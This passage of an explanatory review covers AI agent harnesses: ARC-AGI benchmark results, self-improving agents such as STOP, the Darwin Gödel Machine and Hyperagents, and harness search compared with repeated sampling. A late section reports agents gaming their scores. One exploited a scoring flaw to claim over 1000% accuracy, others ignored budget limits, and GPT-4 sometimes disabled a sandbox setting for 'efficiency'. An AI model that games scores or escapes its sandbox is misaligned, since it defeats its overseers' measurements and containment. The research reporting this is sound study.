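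2. Three copies of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each one reads all the candidates with their full reasoning and names the two most likely answers. A judge can also combine parts of several candidates into a new answer.
3. Each judge's top choice earns two points and its other choice earns one. The harness submits the two answers with the most points.

Land used judges instead of a majority vote because the most common answer to a hard puzzle is often wrong. On one puzzle, 12 candidates gave the same wrong answer, 8 gave a different wrong answer and only one was right. The judges found that most candidates applied the same rule and differed only in how they handled the edge of the grid, so they used their two guesses to cover both possibilities. On the 167 test grids in the public set, judging solved 7 more than voting would have, and combining candidates solved one more. The judges still missed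 17 grids for which at least one candidate was correct.

Land kept the prompts short because step-by-step templates and hints were found to lower scores on the hardest tasks, apparently by pushing the candidates towards the same wrong idea. Land observed this during development, not in a controlled comparison, but it fits Sutton's warning about built-in knowledge.

The leaderboard on the day of the announcement included these entries:

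| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Poetiq's harness with Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |

The harness scored 20 points higher than plain GPT-5.2, at about 20 times the cost. This is a better comparison than the 18.7-point lead over GPT-5.2 Pro that Land emphasises, because plain GPT-5.2 wrote most of the harness's candidate solutions and did all the judging. Failed requests and retries probably inflated the cost, since the same system cost only $19.69 per task on the public set, where it scored 76.1%. Each score comes from a single run, but with 120 tasks the standard error is about four points, so the lead is too large to be chance.

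### Whether newer models absorbed the gain

Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% about nine days after the announcement of Land's result, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July. Land had expected any fixed harness's lead over its best single model to narrow as models improved. But a higher score from a single model doesn't establish that the model has absorbed the harness's gains, because the model may be spending as much on inference as the harness did.

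Deep Think's preview version cost twice as much per task as Land's system, and someone who sends it a single request can't see how much searching Google's servers do before they reply. If the servers generate many attempts and choose among them, the harness still exists but runs behind the API (the interface through which outside software calls a model). ARC Prize expects the best general harness ideas to move behind the API in the same way. Its example is chain of thought, which outside researchers first got from GPT-3 with prompts and OpenAI later built into its reasoning model o1.

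Cost per task helps distinguish the two possibilities. If a model matched Land's 72.9% for about $2 per task, the price of plain GPT-5.2, it would have absorbed what the harness supplied, whereas a model that needed $40 might just be running a similar search on the provider's side. Land reports that models released after the system's December submission had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of its cost, which favours absorption.

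Training on similar puzzles could also explain the rise. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the benchmark's colours for these numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colour code nor ARC-AGI. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train on the reasoning. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened, either incidentally or on purpose. A model trained this way might need no harness on ARC-AGI-2 but still need one on other kinds of puzzles.

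A direct test would run Land's harness with GPT-5.6 Sol and measure the gain in log-odds.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static grids with small turn-based games. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. It isn't told the goal or the controls. In one game, black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line, and the player has to cover every yellow target. Later levels combine the earlier rules with new ones. ARC Prize made 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing models through their APIs, and 55 private ones for its competition.

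The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). It compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number that people take when they first play the game. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game, and the human baseline for a level is the median among those who finished it. If the baseline is h actions and the agent takes a, its score for the level is

min(1.15, (h / a)²).

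An agent scores 25% on a level if it takes twice as many actions as the baseline, and 1% if it takes ten times as many. (The formula printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper squares the 1.15 as well, but the text gives 115% as the maximum.) An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished. In a five-level game, an agent that matches the baseline on four levels and fails the last one scores 10/15, or 67%.

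A typical person would score well below 100%, because the baseline leaves out testers who failed a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%. RHAE also counts only moves in the game. An agent can reason, run code or reread its notes between moves without penalty, so a harness can raise the score by using more inference compute.

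When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the new model's scores on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The table shows four of the six reasoning settings, with the cost of running the whole set of games rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

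| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface. The model receives everything it needs to play, but only what it chooses to write in visible notes carries over to later moves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and uses the provider's own compaction when the conversation grows long.

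OpenAI had explained in July that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its leaderboard score suggested, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra support the same conclusion.

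ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure because the conditions are the same for every provider. The Provider Adapter score shows what Astra can do with the features OpenAI designed for it, but using it to compare companies would mix the effects of their models and their context management. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, made this mistake when Astra came out, comparing its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness.

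At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter added 36 points to Astra's score, while a similar change added 25 to Sol's. The two models played different sets of games, but there is no sign that the stronger model benefited less from its stored reasoning. Part of the gain comes from how OpenAI trains its models. They are trained with their earlier reasoning in view, so the Standard harness puts them in an unfamiliar situation by deleting it. This would also explain why, in the table, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no hidden reasoning than with a little. With none, it may have done its thinking in the notes, which the harness kept.

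A harness can stop discarding reasoning only once, so any further gain has to come from another change. This benchmark has almost no room left to measure one, because Astra's score on the official leaderboard was still 99.9% on 13 November, when Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) consulted it for *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*

### VISTA and the public games

Before Astra, the highest scores came from harnesses that researchers had built for these games and tested on the 25 public ones. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) raised Sol's score from 13.33 to 99.00 and Claude Opus 5's from 40.68 to 100.00, although Opus 5 ran at a higher reasoning setting in VISTA than in the official harness. With VISTA, Opus 5 finished every game, using 57.4% fewer actions than the human baseline.

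VISTA shows the model each state of the game as a picture and stores every frame, including animation frames. The model can enlarge part of any stored frame, compare frames from different turns or read the exact colour values of selected pixels. In one game, after the board had reset, the model fetched four frames from the previous 22 turns and used them to rebuild the map. The model also keeps two note files, one for the rules of the game and one for the current position. After compaction, it can still consult the notes and the stored frames.

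Han and colleagues added the parts to Sol's harness one at a time:

| Harness | RHAE | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness, with the grid as text | 13.33 | |
| Pictures in place of text | 47.32 | +33.99 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 | +4.34 |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.82 | +14.16 |
| Two note files and advice on using them | 70.05 | +4.23 |
| Stored frames that the model can inspect | 94.10 | +24.05 |
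| Exact pixel values | 99.00 | +4.90 |

The steps of four or five points could be due to chance. Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged harness ten times on 20 of the public games, and its scores had a standard deviation of 4.0 points.

The gain from each change also depends on what the harness already contains. Pictures added 34 points to the official harness's score. But when Han and colleagues switched the finished VISTA back to text, its score stayed about the same, while token use rose from 30.7 million to 71.9 million per game. A grid takes about 4,000 tokens as text and about 308 as a picture. Pictures probably helped the official harness by leaving room for more of the game's history, which VISTA preserves by other means. The gains from pictures and from stored frames therefore overlap.

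Other harnesses also score at or near the maximum. Tycho scores 100 with both Sol and Opus 5, and Retrodict scores 99.86 with Sol. In both, the model writes a program that simulates the game and checks its predictions, whereas VISTA's model reasons in ordinary language about pictures. Because the scores are so close to the maximum, the public games can no longer show which approach is better. Changing the harness automatically during play may help on harder games. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an AI revised an already well-engineered harness for each game, which beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80% at equal budgets.

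Headline comparisons can also exaggerate these gains. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares the SDK's score using Opus 5 with the model's official score of 30.16% on the semi-private games. Only ARC Prize runs those games, so the 99.95% almost certainly comes from the easier public ones, where Opus 5 scores 40.68% in the official harness.

### What a specialised harness shows about general ability

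ARC Prize keeps harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 off its official leaderboard. It wants to measure how a model handles problems that nobody prepared it for, and it argues that a score achieved with a specialised harness partly reflects the intelligence of the person who built the harness. To illustrate this, it published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

ARC Prize also hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% either way. ARC Prize concludes that performance on familiar games doesn't carry over to new ones. But neither game was among the three used to build the harnesses, so the Duke harness transferred to one new game and failed on another.

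One reply is that people use tools too. Someone learning an unfamiliar game at home might take notes, draw a map or write a short program, and would still get the credit for learning it. ARC Prize partly answers this by noting that its human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, so a model with those tools is not playing under the same conditions. But the testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, which the Standard harness prevents models from doing, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test in that respect.

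The comparison with people is more convincing when the agent makes its own tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that provides a sandbox for running code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then one for combat and another for dealing with moving patrols, and checked their predictions against the game. A person supplied the sandbox, which would be useful for almost any task, and the model wrote the code specific to the game. Models can also write whole ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, but the results are much less consistent.

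VISTA uses tools chosen with ARC-AGI-3 in mind, but it gives the model the same short prompt in every game, with no hints about particular rules. With minimal changes, it also raised Sol's scores on two sets of browser games and raised accuracy on 39 visual tracking questions from 41.0% to 63.2%. These results are evidence that visual memory and inspection help beyond one benchmark, though all of the tests are still visual puzzles and games.

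How well VISTA would do on unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games is unknown. Han and colleagues acknowledge that both of their models came out after the public games and may have been trained on them. Harness builders can't easily check this because, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on another such harness, ARC Prize doesn't release the other 110 games for general academic use. Nor can they use the competition on the private games to test models such as Sol and Opus 5, which run only on their developers' servers. The competition allows one graphics processor for nine hours with no network access, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026).

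## Agents that rewrite their own code

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to help it play a single game. Several research groups have gone further and built agents that repeatedly edit the harness they run in and keep the changes. The groups present these systems as evidence that harness improvements can compound.

Results from an agent that rewrites its own code can support three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that the harness improved, which a rise in task scores is enough to show. A stronger claim is that the agent got better at improving harnesses. Testing this requires giving the old and new agents the same improvement task and the same budget. The strongest claim is that the rate of improvement rose, so that each round gains more than the last for equal effort. Task scores can rise for many rounds even if both of the stronger claims are false.

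### The Self-Taught Optimizer

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short program called an improver. The improver takes a piece of code and a function that scores it, asks GPT-4 for several better versions, and returns the highest-scoring one. Since the improver is also code, it can take itself as input. For this, the paper scores each improver by its meta-utility, the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of ordinary tasks.

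Each round then goes as follows:

1. The current improver receives its own code and the meta-utility function.
2. It asks GPT-4 for new versions of that code.
3. It tries the new versions on the tasks and returns the best one.
4. That version becomes the improver for the next round.

In symbols, I(t) = I(t−1) applied to (û, I(t−1), L), where û is the meta-utility and L is the language model, which never changes.

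The main test task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. A hidden rule labels each string according to whether certain bits contain an odd number of ones. Some of the labels are wrong, and a program has to predict the labels of new strings. The original improver scored about 61% with GPT-4. The average score on fresh puzzles over five runs rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement. A hand-written improver that kept refining its best solution scored 64.2%.

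GPT-4 came up with well-known search methods, such as keeping several good candidates at once, or exploring widely at first and more cautiously as the budget ran out. Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers after four rounds and tested it on five new tasks without further changes. It beat the original on all five, but the gains varied widely. It scored 75.1% against the original's 21.2% on finding solutions to logical formulas, and 22.1% against 20.6% on assigning facilities to locations.

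STOP produced a better harness. Because this harness's job is to improve programs, the results on the new tasks also show that it became better at improving puzzle solutions. Zelikman and colleagues point out that it need not also have become better at improving improvers. A control loop in which the original improver did all the editing would have helped settle whether it had, but their two baselines for the puzzle were the hand-written improver and a single chain-of-thought attempt. Three rounds of gains are also too few to show that the rate of improvement was rising.

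### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for an agent built on a language model, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents and repeats these steps 80 times:

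1. Pick a parent from the archive.
2. Have OpenAI's model o1 read the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, then write a request for one new feature.
3. Have the parent carry out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on 10 coding tasks. If it passes this check, test it on 50 more, and test the strongest agents on a further 140 when the benchmark is SWE-bench Verified.
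5. Add the child to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working children. An agent's weight is

1 / (1 + e^(−10(p − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where p is its success rate and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and already has four such children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick the weaker agent.

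The first agent had only a command line and a crude editor that could show or replace whole files. All versions used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for editing their own code. For the tests they used the same model on SWE-bench Verified and o3-mini on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

| Set-up | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
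|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Archive kept, but the starting agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Agents edit themselves, always branching from the best one | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Agents edit themselves, only the latest version kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the control that STOP lacked, with the starting agent kept as a fixed editor. The search still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench Verified and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on recursion. Letting agents edit themselves added the other 10 or 11 points, but only when the archive let the system go back to agents other than the best or latest one.

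Those 10 or 11 points are evidence that the agents became better at improving harnesses. The full system also produced more agents that could still edit code, 51.3% compared with 32.5% under the fixed editor. The comparison held the number of rounds equal but not the budget. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while each stripped-down run cost about $10,000. The fixed editor's gains tapered off quickly, so a bigger budget might not have closed the gap. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that a ten-point difference is not due to chance.

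The search also overfit to its own tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which the search had not used, the best agent improved from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points compared with 24 on the search tasks.

The winning agent's new parts resembled those of SWE-agent. It could view a file by line numbers and replace a specific string instead of the whole file. It rejected patches that were empty or touched only test files, and then tried again. The search also produced a step in which a model chooses among several attempts. On the same 200 SWE-bench tasks, the human-built harness OpenHands scored 51.0% with the same model. The search started well below the best open design of the time and ended at roughly its level. Some of the gain came from extra inference compute, since the better agents generally cost more to run.

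Zhang and colleagues then put other models into the starting agent and the best agent.

| Benchmark | Model in the agent | Starting agent | Best agent | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 1.39 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 1.83 |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 0.50 |
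| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 0.98 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 0.06 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 0.05 |

The paper interprets all these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this, and the newer Claude model gained even more than the one used in the search. On Polyglot, however, the harness that doubled o3-mini's score did almost nothing for the Claude models, which already scored higher in the starting harness than o3-mini did in the finished one. Either the Claude models could already do what the harness supplied, or the harness had adapted to o3-mini's particular faults.

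Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent from the Polyglot search. That agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 percentage points more than the starting agent.

The paper describes self-acceleration as a future possibility and leaves open whether a longer run would keep producing gains. In the line of agents that led to the best one, the score dipped twice, at rounds 4 and 56.

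The design assumes that an agent with a high coding score is also good at editing agents. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), one of its successors, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, instead guides its search with a measure defined on an agent's clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. An agent can then be valuable because of its descendants, regardless of its own score.

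### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that turns a failure into a feature request is specific to coding, and the agent can't change it. Practice at coding might help an agent edit its own code, but practice at writing poetry probably wouldn't. Jenny Zhang, who co-led the Darwin Gödel Machine work, and her colleagues addressed both limits in a follow-up, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026).

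A hyperagent is a single program made up of a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which edits programs, including itself. Both start out minimal. The task agent makes a single call to the model. The meta agent gets the location of the code, the earlier test results and the number of rounds left, and is told to change any part of the code. The archive and the choice of parents work as before, and the hyperagent can't edit them or the tests.

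On Polyglot, 80 rounds took the full-benchmark score from 8.4% to 26.7%, slightly below the older system's 30.7%. Making the improvement procedure editable brought no visible advantage in coding. It mattered more on two other jobs, where each method ran for 100 rounds:

| Set-up | Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | Writing reward functions for a simulated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.0 | 0.060 |
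| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| The same, with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |

These results are medians of five runs on held-out tasks. The starting program scored zero on paper review only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, which exaggerates the gains. Hyperagents did not significantly beat the version adapted by hand, so the clearest benefit is avoiding that manual work.

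The experiment that matters most for recursion measured how well a meta agent improves task agents. Its metric, imp@k, is the gain in test score from a starting task agent to the best one that a frozen meta agent can produce in k attempts. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the runs on paper review and robotics and tested them on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. With 50 attempts, the median gain was 0.0 for the original meta agent and 0.630 for the hyperagents from earlier runs. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same test.

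This is the best evidence in any of these systems that an agent became better at improving agents. The agent had acquired fairly mundane habits. It kept a table of scores by generation and a file of notes on what had worked, so it no longer started each edit from scratch. But the baseline was very low. The original meta agent usually couldn't get the task agent to answer in the right format within 50 attempts, a problem a competent engineer would have fixed at once. Beating it doesn't show how the evolved improver compares with a good human-written one. The statistical evidence is also thin. With five runs per method, the paper's significance test can give a p-value below 0.05 only if the test is one-sided and all five pairs favor the same method.

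The mathematics-grading experiments also show what happened with a longer search:

| Starting point | Rounds | Does the meta agent keep editing itself? | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 50 | no | 0.0 |
| Program from earlier runs | 50 | no | 0.630 |
| Original program | 200 | yes | 0.610 |
| Program from earlier runs | 200 | yes | 0.640 |
| ProofAutoGrader, a human-built grader | none | | 0.670 |
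| ProofAutoGrader with a meta agent from earlier runs | 200 | yes | 0.700 |

The program from earlier runs scored 0.0 before it adapted to the new job, then gained 63 points in 50 rounds. A separate search that ran four times as long and could keep editing the improver ended only one point higher. The gains seem to flatten, though two separate searches don't form a single curve. After 200 rounds, the original program was three points behind, a difference that was not significant. Earlier self-improvement gave the program from earlier runs a head start but not a clearly higher final score.

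In notes saved during one run on paper review, a hyperagent recorded 63% accuracy at generation 55, 61% at generation 64 and 52% at generation 66, when an overcorrection had led it to accept 94% of the papers. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Searches over whole harnesses

Meta-Harness, which Lee and colleagues published in March 2026, uses a separate coding agent to improve another agent's harness. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the coding agent can search a folder containing the code, scores and full run records of every earlier harness. It rewrites the whole harness, tests the result on development tasks and repeats. The best harness is then used on new tasks and with other models, and Shah and Kathrotia report that the harnesses' core structure carried over to the other models. When the coding agent saw only scores or short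 summaries instead of the full records, the search stalled near the starting score.

Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), by Lin and colleagues, followed in April. It splits the harness into separate files for components such as the system prompt, memory and helper agents, so an editor can change one without touching the rest. According to the Self-Harness paper, a stronger outside agent does the editing in both systems. Better scores in either system are therefore evidence only of a better harness. The scores also need to be compared with repeated sampling, which gives the unchanged harness more attempts, and AHE does not beat repeated sampling.

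Self-Harness, a June paper by Zhang and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has a model edit its own harness. Each round runs a fixed model on a set of tasks and groups its failures. Failures share a group only if they match on what the test finally rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed and the general habit behind that behaviour. The same model, running in its current harness, then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one group. The loop merges into the next harness every edit that raises the score on at least one of two task sets without lowering it on the other.

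Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line jobs, gave these pass rates:

| Model | Tasks whose failures the model saw | Tasks used only to vet edits |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |

All three models also scored higher on SWE-bench Verified (by 3.5 to 22.0 points) and on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across simulated apps (by 10.3 to 40.6 points). The final harnesses differed by model. MiniMax's edits pushed it to create the required output files earlier, while GLM-5's edits preserved its settings between shell commands.

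Some of this is probably chance. MiniMax gained three times as much on held-out tasks as on the tasks it had learned from, the opposite of what we would expect if the edits worked by fixing observed failures. The rule for keeping edits is also lenient. If scores vary randomly between runs, an edit with no effect will pass roughly a quarter to a third of the time. Merging assumes that the gains from the surviving edits add up, and the loop described in the paper has no step for undoing a bad merge.

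Task pass rates don't measure whether the edits also made the model a better editor. Testing that requires something like imp@k or the fixed-editor control from the Darwin Gödel Machine.

*Harness²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does test the improver, though a different kind. Its system edits the harness separately for each new task. It proposes two changed harnesses, one aimed at general habits and one at the subject matter, runs both on the task, and combines whatever seemed to help. It then saves the lessons in a library for later edits, but the next task starts again from the original harness. Libraries built with a larger search budget led to better edits later, and a library from one set of professional tasks helped on another. The improvement procedure therefore got better through its notes, while the model doing the editing, usually Claude Opus 4.8, stayed the same. Weaker models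 did the tasks.

A single round of this raised scores by up to 11.5 points on WorkBuddy-Bench, a set of office and coding jobs. Widening the search from four runs of each task to about twenty raised them by up to 3.9 more points. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the model, the wider search beat Meta-Harness in every category. However, the comparison favours the wider search because it gets many tries at each task, while Meta-Harness searches beforehand and then runs one finished harness.

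### Agents that gamed their scores

In STOP, one program received an accuracy above 1000% on a bit-string puzzle because of a flaw in the scoring function. The function originally compared two lists of predictions and divided the number of matches by the number of questions. The program returned its predictions in an array of a different shape, which made the comparison count far more matches than there were questions.

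The budget limits on model calls failed more gradually. When the scoring did not strictly enforce them, most generated programs obeyed them at first. Programs that ignored the limits got better results, so the loop selected those. At least one version tried to create a new copy of the model object with a larger allowance.

Zelikman and colleagues also measured how often a model switched off a safety setting in the original improver that made code run in a sandbox. In 10,000 attempts at improving the program, GPT-4 produced code that appeared to avoid the sandbox 0.42% of the time, compared with 0.12% for GPT-3.5. Adding a comment that prohibited changing the setting did not reduce the rate. Comments in the generated code gave efficiency as the reason for the change. The check only searched the code for two strings, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

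The Darwin Gödel Machine carried a different risk, because o1's prompt for diagnosing a failed SWE-bench task included that task's hidden tests, and o1 could have passed the answers to the agent through its feature requests. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this. The SWE-bench agent also scored well on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its search, which is further evidence that it had learned something general.

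Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the grader and its logs in read-only storage outside the agent's reach. That would stop an agent from changing its own scores or inventing test records. It would not have prevented the 1000% accuracy, because in that case the scoring code ran as written.

### Why a fixed model sets a ceiling

All of these systems keep the model's weights fixed throughout. Harness edits can remove failures that the harness caused, leaving those that come from the model's own limits. Shah and Kathrotia describe how an automatic analysis can tell the two apart. If the model's reasoning identifies the right fix but the editing tool rejects it, the harness is at fault. If every tool call works and the information stays in the model's context, but each attempt still gets the logic wrong, another harness edit is unlikely to help.

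An improver can therefore get much better without the gains getting any larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 20 of 100 tasks in its first harness and could solve 60 in the best possible one. An improver that fixes a quarter of the remaining avoidable failures each round raises the score from 20 to 30, 37.5 and then 43.1. One that fixes a quarter, then a third, then half raises it from 20 to 30, 40 and 50. The second improver doubles its skill, yet it gains 10 points every round and has at most 10 left to gain. On a fixed set of tasks, a better improver mainly reaches the ceiling sooner. This matches the hyperagents result on mathematics grading, where a much better improver had a long head start but reached about the same final score.

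The underlying model limits how well an agent can edit its own code, as well as how well it does its tasks. When Zelikman and colleagues ran STOP with GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, only 3 of 25 runs produced an improvement of at least 3%, and the average score fell over successive rounds. GPT-3.5's ideas were often reasonable, but its code for them was too simple or wrong, and the damaged improver then made the next round of edits.

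Replacing the model can raise the score a harness reaches. The Darwin Gödel Machine took 80 rounds to get from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Putting Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the finished harness then raised the score to 59.5% with no further search, though the same swap had made no difference in the starting harness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could also update the model by rewriting its own training script. They left this out because of the computation needed to train a model, which editing a harness avoids.

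## Harness search against simply making more attempts

A harness search that runs for five rounds has attempted each of its tasks at least five times. An agent that kept its original harness would also do better with five attempts than with one, so a fair comparison requires giving both the same number of attempts. Wang and colleagues made that comparison in July 2026. They also tested evolved harnesses on held-out tasks, because earlier studies had used a benchmark's tests to guide the search and then reported scores on the same benchmark.

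### Four ways to spend five attempts

They used the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark in the Self-Harness study. Every method started from a minimal harness with one shell tool and had a budget of five attempts per task:

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts in the unchanged harness and submits one of them.
- Sequential refinement also leaves the harness alone, but before each new attempt the agent reads a summary of the previous one.
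- Harness evolution attempts every task once per round. The model then reads reports on all the attempts and edits one harness that the tasks share. Wang and colleagues used AHE for this, but switched off the part that looks for existing harnesses tuned to the benchmark.
- Harness scaling edits the harness separately for each task. After each attempt, the model revises the harness for that task alone and tries again.

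Each method ran under two conditions. In one, the agent had the benchmark's tests, so it knew which attempts had passed and could submit one of those. In the other, the model had to judge its own work. The table gives average pass rates for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

| Method | No tests, one answer | Tests, one answer (pass@1) | Tests, any of five attempts (pass@5) |
|---|---|---|---|
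| Single attempt, starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% | |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Without tests, harness evolution did no better than a single attempt in the starting harness. It scored 0.8 points lower on average, which is well within noise, since GPT-5.4 mini's score in the starting harness differed by 2.5 points between the two conditions. GPT-5.4's score fell further, from 75.3% to 69.7%, which suggests that a model can make its harness worse when it has only its own opinion of what went wrong.

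With tests, parallel sampling's lead over harness evolution looks much larger, at 82.0% to 69.7%, but the two were scored differently. Parallel sampling got credit for a task if any of its five attempts passed the tests, while the evolved harness was scored on single attempts. If both methods get credit for any passing attempt, the lead narrows to 82.0% against 79.0%. Harness evolution used a new version of the harness for each successive attempt, so editing the harness between attempts was no better than leaving it alone.

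Users often have no equivalent of the benchmark's tests, which decide what counts as a correct answer, though someone fixing a bug may have a test that reproduces it. When the model had to choose among its own five attempts, parallel sampling added 4.1 points, compared with 14.4 when the benchmark's tests were used to choose.

The comparison also leaves out the main argument for harness evolution, that a finished harness can be reused. Suppose a team spends five attempts on each of 45 tasks to evolve a harness, then uses it once on each of 1,000 new tasks. That takes 1,225 attempts, whereas sampling five attempts in parallel on each new task would take 5,000. Even a modest gain would make the search worthwhile if it carried over to the new tasks.

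### The held-out test

Wang and colleagues split Terminal-Bench into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. The three models' average pass rate on the 34 test tasks was 63.2% with both the starting harness and the evolved one. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, about one extra success in 68 attempts, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing. With so few tasks, the test could easily have missed a true gain of several points.

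The model made sensible edits, such as telling the agent to produce required files early and to copy fragile data before changing it. When written advice stopped helping, the model added code that enforced it, such as a check that stopped the agent from finishing while files were missing. Wang and colleagues think a competent agent would discover most of this on its own during a single attempt, so the edits saved time on tasks it could already solve. The agent still couldn't solve a core of hard tasks, and the longer prompt may have cancelled some of the benefit.

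Five rounds could be too few for a search to improve a harness. When Wang and colleagues doubled the budget to ten with Opus 4.6, the held-out score was 63.0%, compared with 63.3% for the starting harness. Longer searches did help in *Evo-Bench* (2026), where the harnesses that Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 built kept improving as the budget grew from 10 rounds in 24 hours to 20 rounds in 48, though one of GLM-5.2's two measures levelled off after 36 hours.

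### Later tests and replies

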